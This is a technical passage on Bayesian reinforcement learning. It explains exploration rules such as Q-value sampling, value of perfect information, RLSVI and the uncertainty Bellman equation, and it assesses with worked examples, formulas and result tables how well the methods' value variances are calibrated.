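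The second problem is heat conduction in a closed cavity, a nonlinear system that follows a partial differential equation. It is closer to the engineering problems the method is meant for. Arnaoutis and colleagues present the two problems as evidence that the filter estimates both values and their uncertainty accurately. But the variances did not rank the errors correctly in the spring problem, so the evidence is weaker for the uncertainty estimates than for the values.

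The filter uses linear features, but an ensemble could in principle represent beliefs about a neural network's weights. Storing a thousand copies of a million weights would take 4 gigabytes, while a full covariance matrix would take 4 terabytes. But updates could then change the weights in at most 999 independent directions. Sampling error would also produce correlations of about 0.03 between unrelated weights, so each reward would slightly change many irrelevant weights.

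## Choosing actions from the uncertainty

An agent that keeps a distribution over action values still needs a rule for turning it into actions.

### Q-value sampling

Dearden and colleagues tested two such rules for Bayesian Q-learning. In Q-value sampling, which Wyatt had proposed for bandit problems, the agent draws one value for each action from its current belief and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore picks each action with the probability that the action is the best, without calculating that probability. Under a normal-gamma belief, the draws come from a Student t distribution with 2α degrees of freedom, centred on the current estimate and scaled by √(β/(λα)).

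The rule does not account for how much better an action might be. Suppose the agent knows that one action is worth 5, and its belief about another action's value is normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The uncertain action has a 16% chance of being better. With a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 10, the chance would still be 16%, so the agent would try the action equally often, although the average gain if it were better and the average loss if it were worse would both be ten times as large.

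### The value of perfect information

The other rule puts a price on what the agent could learn. Let m₁ be the highest mean among the actions in the current state and m₂ the second highest. Suppose the agent could find out the true value μ of one action. The discovery improves its decision only if it changes its choice, which can happen in two cases:

- The action is the apparent best, and μ turns out to be below m₂. The agent switches to the runner-up and gains m₂ − μ.
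- The action is any other one, and μ turns out to be above m₁. The agent switches to it and gains μ − m₁.

Otherwise the gain is zero. The value of perfect information (VPI) is the average gain under the agent's current belief about μ. Trying an action with mean m lowers expected reward by m₁ − m, so the agent picks the action with the largest VPI − (m₁ − m), which is also the action with the largest m + VPI.

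Dearden and colleagues call the rule myopic, and it only roughly measures the value of exploring. It overestimates the benefit of trying an action once, because one try gives the agent a single observation rather than the action's true value. They suggest multiplying VPI by a constant to account for this. But the rule can also underestimate the benefit, because it counts the gain from discovering a better action only once, while the agent can use that action on every later visit to the state.

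For an action other than the apparent best, the average gain is the integral of (μ − m₁)p(μ) over all μ above m₁. Splitting μ − m₁ into (m − m₁) + (μ − m) gives

VPI = (m − m₁) Pr(μ > m₁) + B(m₁),

where B(x) is the integral of (μ − m)p(μ) over all μ above x. Under a normal-gamma belief, p(μ) is proportional to [1 + λ(μ − m)²/(2β)]^(−α−1/2), which is easy to integrate after multiplying by μ − m. The result, for α above ½, is

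B(x) = Γ(α − ½)/(Γ(α)√π) × √(β/(2λ)) × [1 + λ(x − m)²/(2β)]^(1/2−α).

The same steps for the apparent best action give

VPI = (m₂ − m₁) Pr(μ < m₂) + B(m₂).

*Decentralized Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Online Agent Collaboration* (Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2012) gives this version as a correction of the 1998 formula. In the last bracket of B, the 1998 paper has m²/(2α) where it should have λ(x − m)²/(2β). The factors in front of the bracket are equivalent in the two versions.

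Teacy and colleagues show that the 1998 formula for the value of perfect information (VPI) cannot be right. Adding the same constant to every value should leave VPI unchanged, because the gains depend only on differences between values, but it changes the formula's result. If the constant is large enough, the result can even be negative, although a gain never is.

### One choice in numbers

In the earlier example, the two actions have estimated values 5 and 4 and standard deviations 0.1 and 3. Let α be 2 for both. The first action then has λ = 100 and β = 1, and the second has λ = 1 and β = 9.

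For the second action, B(5) = 1.061 × (1 + 1/18)^(−1.5) = 0.978, and the chance that its value exceeds 5 is 0.331. Its VPI is therefore −1 × 0.331 + 0.978 = 0.647.

| | Mean | VPI | Mean + VPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 5 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| Second action | 4 | 0.65 | 4.65 |

The agent takes the first action, because trying the second gives up 1 in expected value for information worth only 0.65. Q-value sampling would take the second about a third of the time. The VPI rule switches to the second action once the standard deviation of that action's value exceeds about 4.1. At a standard deviation of 5, the VPI is 1.32, and the mean plus the VPI is 5.32.

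The 1998 formula gives the second action a VPI of 0.095 − 0.331 = −0.24. Raising the standard deviation to 5 leaves it at −0.24, so the agent would still not explore. Subtracting 5 from both means raises the 1998 result to 0.43 but leaves the corrected one at 0.65. The error therefore suppresses exploration most when values are far from zero. If the program behind the 1998 experiments used the printed formula, the results may understate how well the rule performs.

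### The 1998 experiments

Dearden and colleagues compared the two rules, each with moment updating and with mixture updating, on three problems:

- **Chain.** One action moves the agent along a line of states and pays nothing until the end, where it pays 10 each time. The other returns the agent to the start and pays 2. With probability 0.2, the agent performs the opposite action. The discount factor is 0.99.
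- **Loop.** Two five-step loops start from the same state. One pays 1 per round. The other pays 2, but only if the agent chooses the right action at every step.
- **Maze.** The agent earns a reward at the goal that depends on how many of three flags it has collected. A move goes sideways with probability 0.1.

The other methods used Q-learning with either Boltzmann exploration or one of three other rules. Semi-uniform exploration takes a random action with a fixed or slowly changing probability. Interval estimation takes the action with the highest upper confidence limit. IEQL+, by Meuleau and Bourgine, also passes an exploration bonus back from later states to earlier ones.

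Each run had two phases. Each phase lasted 1,000 steps in the chain and the loop, and 20,000 steps in the maze. The table shows the average reward collected in the second phase over ten runs.

| Method | Chain | Loop | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-uniform | 1611.4 | 198.3 | 161.2 |
| Boltzmann | 1623.4 | 200.0 | 1024.3 |
| Interval estimation | 1542.6 | 200.0 | 506.1 |
| IEQL+ | 2557.4 | 292.8 | 253.1 |
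| Q-value sampling, moment | 1894.2 | 262.9 | 176.1 |
| Q-value sampling, mixture | 1306.6 | 236.5 | 121.9 |
| VPI, moment | 2234.0 | 340.0 | 660.0 |
| VPI, mixture | 2417.2 | 340.0 | 1099.5 |

VPI with mixture updating had the highest total in the maze and tied for the highest in the loop. In the maze it collected more than four times as much as IEQL+, but its lead over Boltzmann exploration was only 75, about one and a half standard errors with ten runs. Its advantage was clearer in the first phase, when it collected 817.6 and Boltzmann exploration collected 195.2, so the main benefit was faster learning. IEQL+ had the highest total in the chain, but its lead of 140 is well within the variation between runs.

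In the loop task, an agent that always follows the better loop collects a reward of 400 in 1,000 steps, and one that always follows the worse loop collects 200. The VPI agents averaged 340.0 with a standard deviation of 91.7. Seven runs at 400 and three at 200 would give exactly these figures, so apparently three runs in ten settled on the worse loop.

Dearden and colleagues tuned every method separately for each problem and acknowledge that this makes the results somewhat optimistic. The Bayesian methods have significantly more parameters than IEQL+ or interval estimation, so they had more to gain from tuning.

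Q-value sampling did poorly in the maze with both kinds of updating, and it did worse with mixture updating on all three problems. A likely reason is that mixture updating keeps the beliefs wide for longer. A wide belief makes the draws in Q-value sampling more random, whereas under the VPI rule it gives an action a steady bonus. Random draws are a problem in the maze because the agent must make many good moves in a row to collect anything.

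Teacy and colleagues later used the corrected formula for a team of simulated drones patrolling a road. Two neighbouring drones had to watch the same stretch several times before earning a reward. The researchers calculated VPI separately for each stretch and let the drones coordinate their choices by exchanging messages. Over 4,000 steps, averaged across about 100 runs, Bayesian Q-learning with VPI significantly outperformed a team Q-learning method that took random actions 20% of the time. However, the Bayesian method's performance depended strongly on λ in the prior, and it took 0.2 seconds to choose an action, five times as long as the simpler method.

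### Why fresh draws fail when rewards are distant

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) criticises the 1998 algorithm for drawing new values at every step. Deep exploration is the paper's term for the ability to take several uninformative or penalised steps in order to learn something later, which it illustrates with a problem called deep-sea exploration.

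The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid. At each step it moves down one row, and either left or right. Each move right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure with reward 1 or a bomb with reward −1, with equal probability, and the agent can open it only by choosing right at all N steps. An agent that acts at random opens the chest with probability 1/2^N per episode. For N = 50, it would need about 10¹⁵ episodes on average.

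Acting greedily with some added randomness does not help, because the penalty for moving right makes the agent slightly less likely to go there. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it has seen the chest learns the best policy within N episodes. An agent that draws a complete value function from its posterior before each episode, and follows it to the end, assumes there is treasure half the time, so it can expect to learn the best policy within 2N episodes, or 100 for N = 50.

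The complete draw helps only if the values in different states are linked. Take N = 10, and suppose the agent has already learned which action moves right. Its belief then contains two possible value functions. Right is the best action in every diagonal cell if the chest holds a treasure, and in none of them if it holds a bomb. A table of independent beliefs can represent the even chance in each cell, but not the fact that all the cells depend on the same chest. The probability of reaching the chest in one episode is then:

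| | New draw at each step | One draw per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Independent beliefs | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |
| Joint belief | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |

Drawing values once per episode does not help if the table treats them as independent, because the ten draws are still inconsistent with one another. A joint belief does not help either if the agent draws new values at each step.

Optimistic beliefs can reduce the problem. If the belief in each cell gives moving right a 90% chance of being the better action, an agent that draws independently in each cell reaches the chest in 35% of episodes. For N = 50 this falls to 0.5%, so beliefs have to be more optimistic the further away the reward is.

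Osband and colleagues also argue that myopic exploration fails here, because moving right from the first cell gives the agent no immediate information once it knows what its actions do there. The VPI rule of 1998 is less short-sighted because it estimates the gain from learning an action's true value, which includes all later rewards. It can therefore lead the agent towards a distant uncertain reward, but only after updates have carried the uncertainty back to the current state. Its choices also do not vary randomly while the beliefs stay the same, which may be why it did so much better than Q-value sampling in the maze.

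### Drawing a function from the GPTD posterior

The GPTD posterior already links the values of different states. But an agent with continuous states cannot draw the value of every state in advance. *Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Using Gaussian Process*, by Fan, Chen and Wang, solves this by drawing values only as the agent needs them:

1. At the first state, draw a value for each action from the posterior, and take the action with the highest draw.
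2. At each later state, condition the posterior on the values already drawn in this episode for the actions taken, then draw values for the new actions.
3. At the end of the episode, discard the draws and update the posterior with the rewards.

Suppose two action values both have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the draw for the first is 1.5 above its posterior mean, the draw for the second is centered 1.35 above its posterior mean, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The agent therefore stays optimistic about similar situations throughout the episode.

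The standard measure of exploration is regret, which is the reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Bayesian regret is this loss averaged over the prior distribution of problems. Fan and colleagues state that Bayesian regret after T steps, in episodes of length H, is at most of order √(HT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound assumes deterministic transitions and jointly normal optimal values, and it does not grow with the number of states.

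However, the proof has a gap because it treats the regret of each episode as a normal variable with mean zero. Without discounting, the expected regret of an episode cannot be negative, so a mean of zero would imply that the agent loses nothing by exploring. For random transitions, the paper bounds only the accumulated error in the value of a single state.

The experiment used the Cart-Pole task, with episodes of up to 200 steps. On average over five runs, sampling from the posterior clearly outperformed both GPTD and a deep Q-network with occasional random actions. The comparison with GPTD is more informative because only the exploration rule differs.

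Fan and colleagues also trained the agent on ten recorded episodes before it began. A mix of five successful and five failed episodes worked better than ten successful ones. The failures covered states that a successful run never reaches, so the agent started with less uncertainty about them.

### Uncertainty-driven choices with KTD

KTD also maintains a joint belief, here about the weights of the value function. *Managing Uncertainty within the KTD Framework* (Geist and Pietquin, 2011) begins with a rule that ignores the estimated values and picks each action with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its value. If two actions have standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, the agent picks the more uncertain one 97% of the time.

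This rule suits a training period in which rewards do not matter. KTD-Q can use the rule because it learns the optimal values whatever the agent does. On the pendulum problem described earlier, KTD-Q learned nearly twice as fast with this rule as with random actions during the first 100 episodes. The episodes were only about 10% longer, so the extra data cannot explain the improvement.

For an agent that must also earn rewards, Geist and Pietquin compared three rules with ε-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action with the highest estimate and otherwise a random one. With Q̂ for the estimate and σ for its standard deviation, the rules are:

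- **Confident-greedy:** take the action with the highest Q̂ + cσ, where c is a constant.
- **Bonus-greedy:** take the action with the highest Q̂ + bσ²/(b₀ + σ²), where b and b₀ are constants.
- **Thompson:** draw one weight vector from the joint belief and take the action with the highest value under those weights.

The first test of the rules was a bandit with ten actions. The best action gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others gave a reward of 1 with a probability drawn between 0 and 0.5. Across 1,000 experiments, all three rules chose the best action more often than ε-greedy exploration did. Bonus-greedy performed best, and the other two performed about equally well.

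The constants could explain this ranking. Each value started with a variance of 0.1, which gives a bonus of 0.91 under the bonus-greedy rule and 0.09 under the confident-greedy rule. A bandit also has no delayed rewards, so this test cannot show whether a rule explores deeply. The Thompson rule draws new weights at each step, which would be no better than acting at random in the deep-sea problem.

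The second test was a dialogue system that recommends restaurants. The system must find out a simulated user's preferred location, cuisine and price range by choosing among 13 actions, such as asking a question or confirming an answer. The reward is 25 for each correct preference, −75 for each wrong one and −300 for each missing one. The value function had 351 weights.

Averaged over eight trials, bonus-greedy learned faster than ε-greedy and produced better, more stable policies. After relatively few dialogues, it came close to least-squares policy iteration, which learns from a complete batch of recorded data. Geist and Pietquin did not report results for the Thompson or confident-greedy rules on this problem.

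### Randomised least-squares value iteration

Osband and colleagues avoid storing a posterior over value functions. Their method, randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), produces each draw by fitting the value function to deliberately altered data. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

1. Add independent normal noise to every reward it has observed.
2. Draw a weight vector from the prior.
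3. Fit the action values for the last step by least squares, with a penalty for departing from the drawn weights.
4. Use those values to calculate targets for one step earlier, fit again, and continue back to the start of the episode.
5. Take the action with the highest fitted value throughout the episode.

For linear regression with normal noise, such a fit is an exact draw from the posterior. Suppose an unknown number has a prior variance of 1, and the agent has three readings of it, each with a noise variance of 1. The fit averages the three altered readings and the prior draw, so its variance is 1/4, the same as the posterior variance.

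With several steps, the draws only approximately follow a posterior, because the maximum over actions makes the calculation nonlinear. But they preserve the uncertainty that moment updating loses. In the earlier example of a state s that always leads to an unexplored state t, moment updating reduced the variance of s's value to 0.016 after 100 transitions, far below the 0.81 that the uncertainty about t implies. In a discounted version of RLSVI with the prior and noise variances both set to 1, each draw for s uses the value drawn for t in the same episode, so the variance for s is 0.80. The draws for s and t are also strongly correlated, even though the agent doesn't store a covariance matrix.

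The noise has to stay the same for all the backward steps. If the agent drew new noise at each step, it would be optimistic about a distant reward in some steps and pessimistic in others, and the optimism and pessimism would partly cancel before reaching the current state.

*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) presents an earlier version, which draws the weights for each step directly from a Gaussian posterior. When the values are stored in a table, *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) gives another equivalent description, in which the agent estimates a model of the environment, adds noise to it and solves for the best policy.

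Osband and colleagues prove that the tabular version has a Bayesian regret of at most order H√(SAHL), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and L the number of episodes. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√L, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order H√(SAL) on every problem. The two bounds differ by a factor of √H but are not directly comparable, because the first is an average under a particular prior and the second concerns the worst case.

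This guarantee is stronger than the convergence theorem for Bayesian Q-learning, which gives no rate. It does not cover value functions that generalise between states, which are the main reason for using RLSVI.

### Neural networks and ensembles

*Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) bases exploration on uncertainty about only the last layer of a network, an approach that *Kalman meets Bellman* also suggests. The agent learns as in Double DQN, but fits the last layer with Bayesian linear regression. It draws a weight vector for each action from the posterior and takes the action whose weights give the highest value.

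With 512 features and 18 actions, the covariance matrices would have about 4.7 million entries in total, which is practical. A draw is also consistent across states with similar features. But the regression uses targets from a separate, fixed network, so in the example of s and t, the variance of s would again shrink towards zero as the transitions repeat. RLSVI avoids this by calculating its targets from the same draw.

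Neural networks can also be trained on altered data, using an ensemble. Osband and colleagues describe a version of RLSVI that uses the statistical bootstrap instead of added noise, resampling the observed transitions with replacement. An agent can train several networks on different resamples and follow one of them in each episode. The bootstrap does not require a noise variance, and the amount of variation can differ between states depending on the data.

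Resampling cannot create uncertainty about something the agent has never observed. In the deep-sea problem, the data contain nothing about the chest's contents until the agent opens it, so every resample indicates that moving right only reduces reward. The networks therefore need different priors as well as different data.

Another common approach uses a model of how familiar each state is to add a bonus for states the agent has rarely visited. Osband and colleagues accept that this can work well, but only if the model's measure of similarity between states suits the task. They also object that such bonuses treat the uncertainty in different states separately, which can make learning much less efficient.

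An approximate posterior that predicts well may still lead to poor choices of action. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, combined a range of approximate Bayesian neural networks with Thompson sampling on contextual bandits, where the agent sees some information before each choice. Many methods that had succeeded in supervised learning underperformed. Slowly converging uncertainty estimates were one difficulty, because the agent has to act on them while they are still wrong. Bootstrapped targets would introduce additional errors, but they played no part in these failures because a bandit has no next state.

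## What the posterior variance measures

A variance is well calibrated if it matches the size of the agent's errors. One test is coverage, which requires 95% intervals to contain the true value about 95% of the time. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a Bayesian posterior as capturing everything the agent knows, subject to the chosen representation. The methods in the previous sections all use restrictive representations, so their variances need checking against an independent standard.

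### The variance implied by a belief about the environment

The rewards and transition probabilities determine the value function, so a belief about them implies a belief about values. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the agent keep a full posterior over models of the environment, following the 1999 work of Dearden and colleagues. The posterior over the values of a fixed policy then follows by sampling:

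1. Draw a complete MDP from the posterior over models.
2. Solve its Bellman equation for the policy.
3. Repeat. The variance of the solutions at a state is the posterior variance of its value.

Jorge, Eriksson and colleagues (2020), in *Inferential Induction*, compute the posterior over value functions by averaging the value distribution for each MDP over the posterior for MDPs. The result still depends on the prior over models, but it needs no separate assumption about how rewards measure values.

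For a finite MDP, the first step is easy. The usual prior for the transition probabilities of a state-action pair is a Dirichlet distribution, which the agent updates by counting how often each next state occurs. Dearden and colleagues show that if the priors for different pairs are independent, the posteriors are too, whereas Bayesian Q-learning has to impose independence on beliefs about values. The second step takes more computation because the agent has to solve a whole MDP for every sample.

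Take the earlier example in which A leads to B or C with reward 0, and both then end the episode. Suppose the agent knows that rewards are deterministic but not how likely each transition is. After five transitions each way from a uniform prior, its belief about the probability of B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.139. With a discount factor of 0.9, the standard deviation of V(A) is therefore

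0.9 × 0.139 × |V(B) − V(C)|.

Ten transitions leave the agent very uncertain about A's value if B and C differ greatly in value, but if B and C are equally good, it doesn't matter where A leads.

### Surprising rewards do not widen a Gaussian belief

GPTD cannot make this distinction. In the formulas of Engel and colleagues, the rewards affect the posterior mean but not the posterior variance, which is

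k(s,s) − k(s)ᵀHᵀ(HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹Hk(s).

The matrix H depends on the discount factor and the order of the states, K depends on the kernel and the states visited, and Σ depends on the noise settings. An agent that knew its route in advance could compute every variance before receiving any reward. The same is true of the linear Kalman filter. Rewards can still affect the variances indirectly, by changing where the agent goes next.

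The table gives the standard deviation of V(A) after ten episodes, five through each state. The filter has one feature per state, independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and white noise with variance 0.1. The normal-gamma belief starts from λ = 1, α = 2 and β = 1 and is updated with complete returns.

| Rewards at B and C | Belief about the MDP | Linear Kalman filter | Normal-gamma belief |
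|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 100 and −100 | 25 | 0.13 | 25 |

The normal-gamma belief follows the reference closely in the last two rows because it estimates the variance of the returns from the data. It needs complete returns to do this, and Bayesian Q-learning doesn't have them.

A posterior variance that stays constant whatever rewards are observed can be correct. If transitions are deterministic and the noise variance is known, the value is a weighted sum of unknown mean rewards, and its exact Gaussian posterior also has this property. The variance is wrong when transitions are stochastic or the noise variance is unknown.

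Fitting the prior and noise variances to the observed rewards helps somewhat. Suppose the designer multiplies both by a common factor c, chosen to make those rewards most probable. For T rewards with predicted covariance S = HKHᵀ + Σ, the best c is rᵀS⁻¹r/T. On the two-state chain, it is 0.74 after the usual reward of 1 but about 7,400 after a reward of 100, which makes every standard deviation 86 times as large as without scaling. But the same factor applies to all states, so a surprising reward in one part of a maze makes the agent less certain everywhere.

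### Repeated targets share an error

Methods that regress on bootstrapped targets have a different problem, which appears from the second update onward. Take again the state s that always leads to an unexplored state t. The agent's estimate of V(t) has an error with variance u. Every target r + γV̂(t) contains that same error, plus fresh noise of variance σ². If V(s) has a prior variance v, a filter that treats the n targets as independent computes the variance

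1/(1/v + n/(σ² + γ²u)).

Averaging the targets removes the fresh noise but not the shared error, so the correct variance is

1/(1/v + 1/(γ²u + σ²/n)).

The two formulas agree for n = 1. As n grows, the first goes to zero and the second to vγ²u/(v + γ²u).

With u = v = 1, σ² = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first formula describes tabular Kalman Filter Q-Learning. Tripp and Shachter include the uncertainty about the next state in their sensor noise, but the filter treats it as new noise at each update. The table shows the results when the true values are drawn independently from the priors and the mean reward is set to satisfy the Bellman equation.

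| Updates | Reported standard deviation | Root-mean-square error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.89 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.90 | 5% |

The estimate also gets worse, because the filter gives increasing weight to targets that all contain the same error. A joint belief about both values would have a standard deviation of 0.69 after one update and 0.67 after ten or more. Moment updating in Bayesian Q-learning fails in the same way. The problem is smaller when the agent also visits t often, since the shared error then shrinks.

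### A posterior over Bellman operators

The small variance in the last row is a reasonable measure of uncertainty about the mean of the bootstrapped target, but not about V(s). Fellows and colleagues show that a bootstrapped target is an unbiased noisy sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed with the current estimates. After 1,000 transitions, the agent has a very precise estimate of r̄(s) + 0.9V̂(t), where V̂(t) is its own estimate of V(t). The true V(s) is r̄(s) + 0.9V(t), and the data provide no information about the difference between V(t) and V̂(t).

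Their framework, Bayesian Bellman operators, makes this dependence explicit. It infers a posterior over the operator for a given value function, averages over that posterior, and searches for a value function that the averaged operator leaves unchanged. Treating the targets as ordinary data omits part of the gradient in this search. Fellows and colleagues point out that the resulting updates need not minimise any objective, so they may not converge.

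In their main theorem, Fellows and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on whichever operator in the model is closest to the true one. With Gaussian noise, any solution is a fixed point of TD learning. The result also holds for an approximation that trains an ensemble of networks with different random priors. This consistency result does not guarantee that intervals have the right width after a finite number of observations. Fellows and colleagues say that the approximate and exact posteriors converge to the same place but represent uncertainty differently.

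The ensemble avoids the shared error in the example. Each network computes targets from its own lagged copy, so networks with different values for t learn correspondingly different values for s. In two control tasks with rare rewards, the ensemble succeeded with all five random seeds. A version without separate lagged copies, which corresponds to a posterior over action values, failed at both tasks, and its uncertainty estimates were unstable. The comparison supports the criticism, but it doesn't show that the ensemble's variances are calibrated, because lagged copies are also a standard way to stabilise non-Bayesian networks.

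*Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) extends the idea to values that depend on the agent's whole history. It models the randomness of the optimal Bellman target separately from the uncertainty about that model's parameters, then averages over both to predict the Bellman operator.

### Narrow intervals around wrong values

A posterior that concentrates on the closest model in its class can have very little variance around a wrong value. The white-noise filter did this in the earlier example with random transitions, where its estimate for B converged to 0.55 instead of 1.

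Intervals can also be too narrow when the estimate is unbiased. Suppose a state ends the episode with a reward of 0 or 10, with equal probability, and the designer sets the noise variance to 0.1 instead of the true 25. After 100 visits, the filter's 95% interval extends 0.06 on either side of the average reward. It contains the true value of 5 only if exactly 50 of the visits gave a reward of 10, which has a probability of 8%.

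The 2005 noise model for GPTD can be overconfident because it treats the overlapping returns within an episode as independent. In a corridor of 50 states with no discounting and a single reward of 0 or 10 at the end, all 50 returns in an episode are identical. If the kernel assumes that the values along the corridor are nearly equal, the model treats one random outcome as 50 independent readings. After 20 episodes, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.16 even when the return variance is correctly set to 25, whereas the average of 20 outcomes has a standard error of 1.1.

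### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Repeated targets lose the uncertainty about later states. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, carry it back explicitly. For a fixed policy π, they define an uncertainty u for each state and action by

u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + Σ π(a′|s′) E[P(s′|s,a)] u(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states and actions. The local term ν covers what the agent doesn't know about this one step:

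ν(s,a) = Var[mean reward] + Q_max² Σ Var[P(s′|s,a)]/E[P(s′|s,a)].

All means and variances are taken over the posterior for the MDP. Q_max, the largest possible value, is the episode length times the largest mean reward. With discounting, the later uncertainty is multiplied by γ². In the example of s and t, where γ = 0.9, repeating the transition from s to t reduces only ν(s), so u(s) never falls below 0.81 times u(t).

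O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is at least as large as the true posterior variance of the action value. The theorem assumes that mean rewards lie in a known range and that the agent cannot return to a state within an episode.

The bound can be loose because it replaces the actual differences between next values with Q_max. Without discounting, the ten episodes through B and C leave V(A) with a standard deviation of 0.28 when the final rewards are 1 and −1. For two-step episodes with rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 0.55. It is still 0.55 if both final rewards are 0, when the true standard deviation is zero. If the designer allows for episodes of 100 steps, the bound rises to 28.

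If states recur, the equation can instead underestimate the uncertainty. Suppose a state always returns to itself and its mean reward has a posterior standard deviation of 1. With γ = 0.99, the value is 100 times the mean reward, so its standard deviation is 100. The discounted equation gives a variance of u = 1/(1 − 0.99²), or a standard deviation of about 7.1, because it adds variances as though each visit had a separate unknown reward. The theorem's assumptions exclude this case, but many problems have recurring states.

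O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the uncertainty equation in a case where it is exact. One action leads to a single reward with variance σ², and the other leads to a chain of H rewards, each with variance σ²/H. The agent knows the transitions, and after n tries of each action both values have variance σ²/n, which is what the equation gives. An exploration bonus that adds up standard deviations along the chain is too large by a factor of √H, or 3.2 for H = 10. Over 500 runs, the agent using the equation found the better action much sooner.

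For Atari games, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate ν, the local term, from the last layer of a neural network, assuming that the regression targets are independent. Tripp and Shachter make a similar assumption, but here it affects only ν, and a second network output learns the rest from the equation. O'Donoghue and colleagues call this version a heuristic because it violates several conditions of the theorem. It improved on a DQN with occasional random actions in 51 of 57 games. However, the agent multiplied its standard deviations by 0.01, a factor chosen by a parameter sweep, and by 0.016 in longer runs of one difficult game, so the scores are not evidence that the original scale was right.

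### Why correct variances are not enough

The variances of the action values, even if exact, don't show how the values vary together. Suppose two actions in state s both lead to state t with reward 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and V(t) has variance 1. Each action is worth 0.9 times V(t), so each value has a variance of 0.81, but the difference between them is certainly zero. If the two values are treated as independent with the same variances, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.27, and an agent that samples from these beliefs would keep switching between identical actions.

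Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) prove in *Successor Uncertainties* that matching the variances implied by a belief about the MDP is neither sufficient nor necessary for exploration by posterior sampling. It is not sufficient because independent symmetric beliefs, centred on the same value for every action in a state, produce any given sequence of L actions with probability at most 1/2^L, however large or small the variances are. It is not necessary because the choice of action depends only on which action has the highest sampled value. Multiplying every sampled value function by ten multiplies every variance by 100 but doesn't change any decision.

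The second result applies only to sampling. A rule that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each estimate does depend on the variances, as Janz and colleagues acknowledge.

Their own method keeps the correlations between action values. It learns successor features, which extend the successor representation from states to features, and puts a Gaussian belief on the weights that map features to rewards. The action values then have covariance ΨWΨᵀ, where Ψ contains the successor features of all state-action pairs and W is the covariance of the reward weights. In the tabular case, this is exactly the covariance implied by a belief about the MDP if the agent treats the observed transition frequencies as certain and only the rewards as unknown.

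The method therefore handles the unexplored state t correctly, since uncertainty about its reward passes to s in full. But it leaves out uncertainty about transitions. In the example with B and C, it would give V(A) almost no variance once the agent has learned both final rewards, whereas the standard deviation under the belief about the MDP is 0.25. Janz and colleagues accept that the method may underestimate uncertainty for this reason.

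They also found a weakness in some exploration tests. In many of these problems, the same action is correct in every state. They prove that a Bayesian network with a single hidden unit and a strictly positive output can ignore the state and still solve such a problem, whatever its length, in a median of one episode. An agent can therefore score well on the test even when its uncertainty about individual states is meaningless.

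### Inferring values and the environment together

Jorge and colleagues attribute these problems to the lack of a model of the MDP. They argue that GPTD's original likelihood implicitly treats the observed transitions as a complete, deterministic description of the environment. The 2005 correlated-noise model relaxes this assumption, but they think the problem remains because a coherent posterior over values also requires a belief about the MDP.

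The method works backward from the last step, computing the distribution of values at each step from the distribution at the next by averaging over possible MDPs. The average has to weight each MDP by its probability given the next step's values, because a high value is evidence for an MDP with high rewards. Using the ordinary posterior instead ignores this dependence. In the state that always returns to itself, it would mean drawing a new mean reward for every step, which gives the standard deviation of 7.1 instead of 100.

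The algorithm samples MDPs and next-step value functions, and weights each pair by how well simulated returns from the MDP match the values. It measures the match with a Gaussian whose variance the designer chooses, and summarises the value distribution at each step as another Gaussian. The algorithm is therefore not free of implicit assumptions and approximations, although Jorge and colleagues describe the framework that way.

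Jorge and colleagues compared the algorithm with other methods on four kinds of finite problem and two continuous ones. It earned about as much reward as methods that simply sample MDPs and plan in them, while Bayesian Q-learning did poorly on the finite problems and GPTD did poorly on the continuous ones. The researchers did not tune the settings exhaustively, and they call the results preliminary. The experiments favour keeping a model but give little reason to prefer this algorithm to plain sampling, and they measure reward rather than the accuracy of the value distributions.

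### Useful learning rates without calibrated variances

A variance can be wrong as a measure of uncertainty and still be useful for learning. Multiplying both the covariance matrix P and the noise variance σ² by 100 makes the reported standard deviations ten times as large but leaves every Kalman gain and estimate unchanged, because learning depends only on the relative sizes of the variances. Tripp and Shachter use their variances only for learning, and their cruder diagonal filter learned better policies in the long run than the full one. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor likewise value the ability to track values that change as the policy improves, which does not require a calibrated posterior.

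This defence has limits, because a variance that shrinks too far also makes learning too slow. Suppose the agent learns the true value of t after 1,000 updates of s. With a constant target variance of 0.91, the estimate for s needs another 1,000 updates to move halfway to its new target. Kalman Filter Q-Learning reduces the sensor noise once t is known, so it needs about 110. A filter whose random-walk noise keeps the gain at 0.01 needs about 70. It learns faster because its designer chose noise that stops the variance from shrinking as it would for a fixed value.

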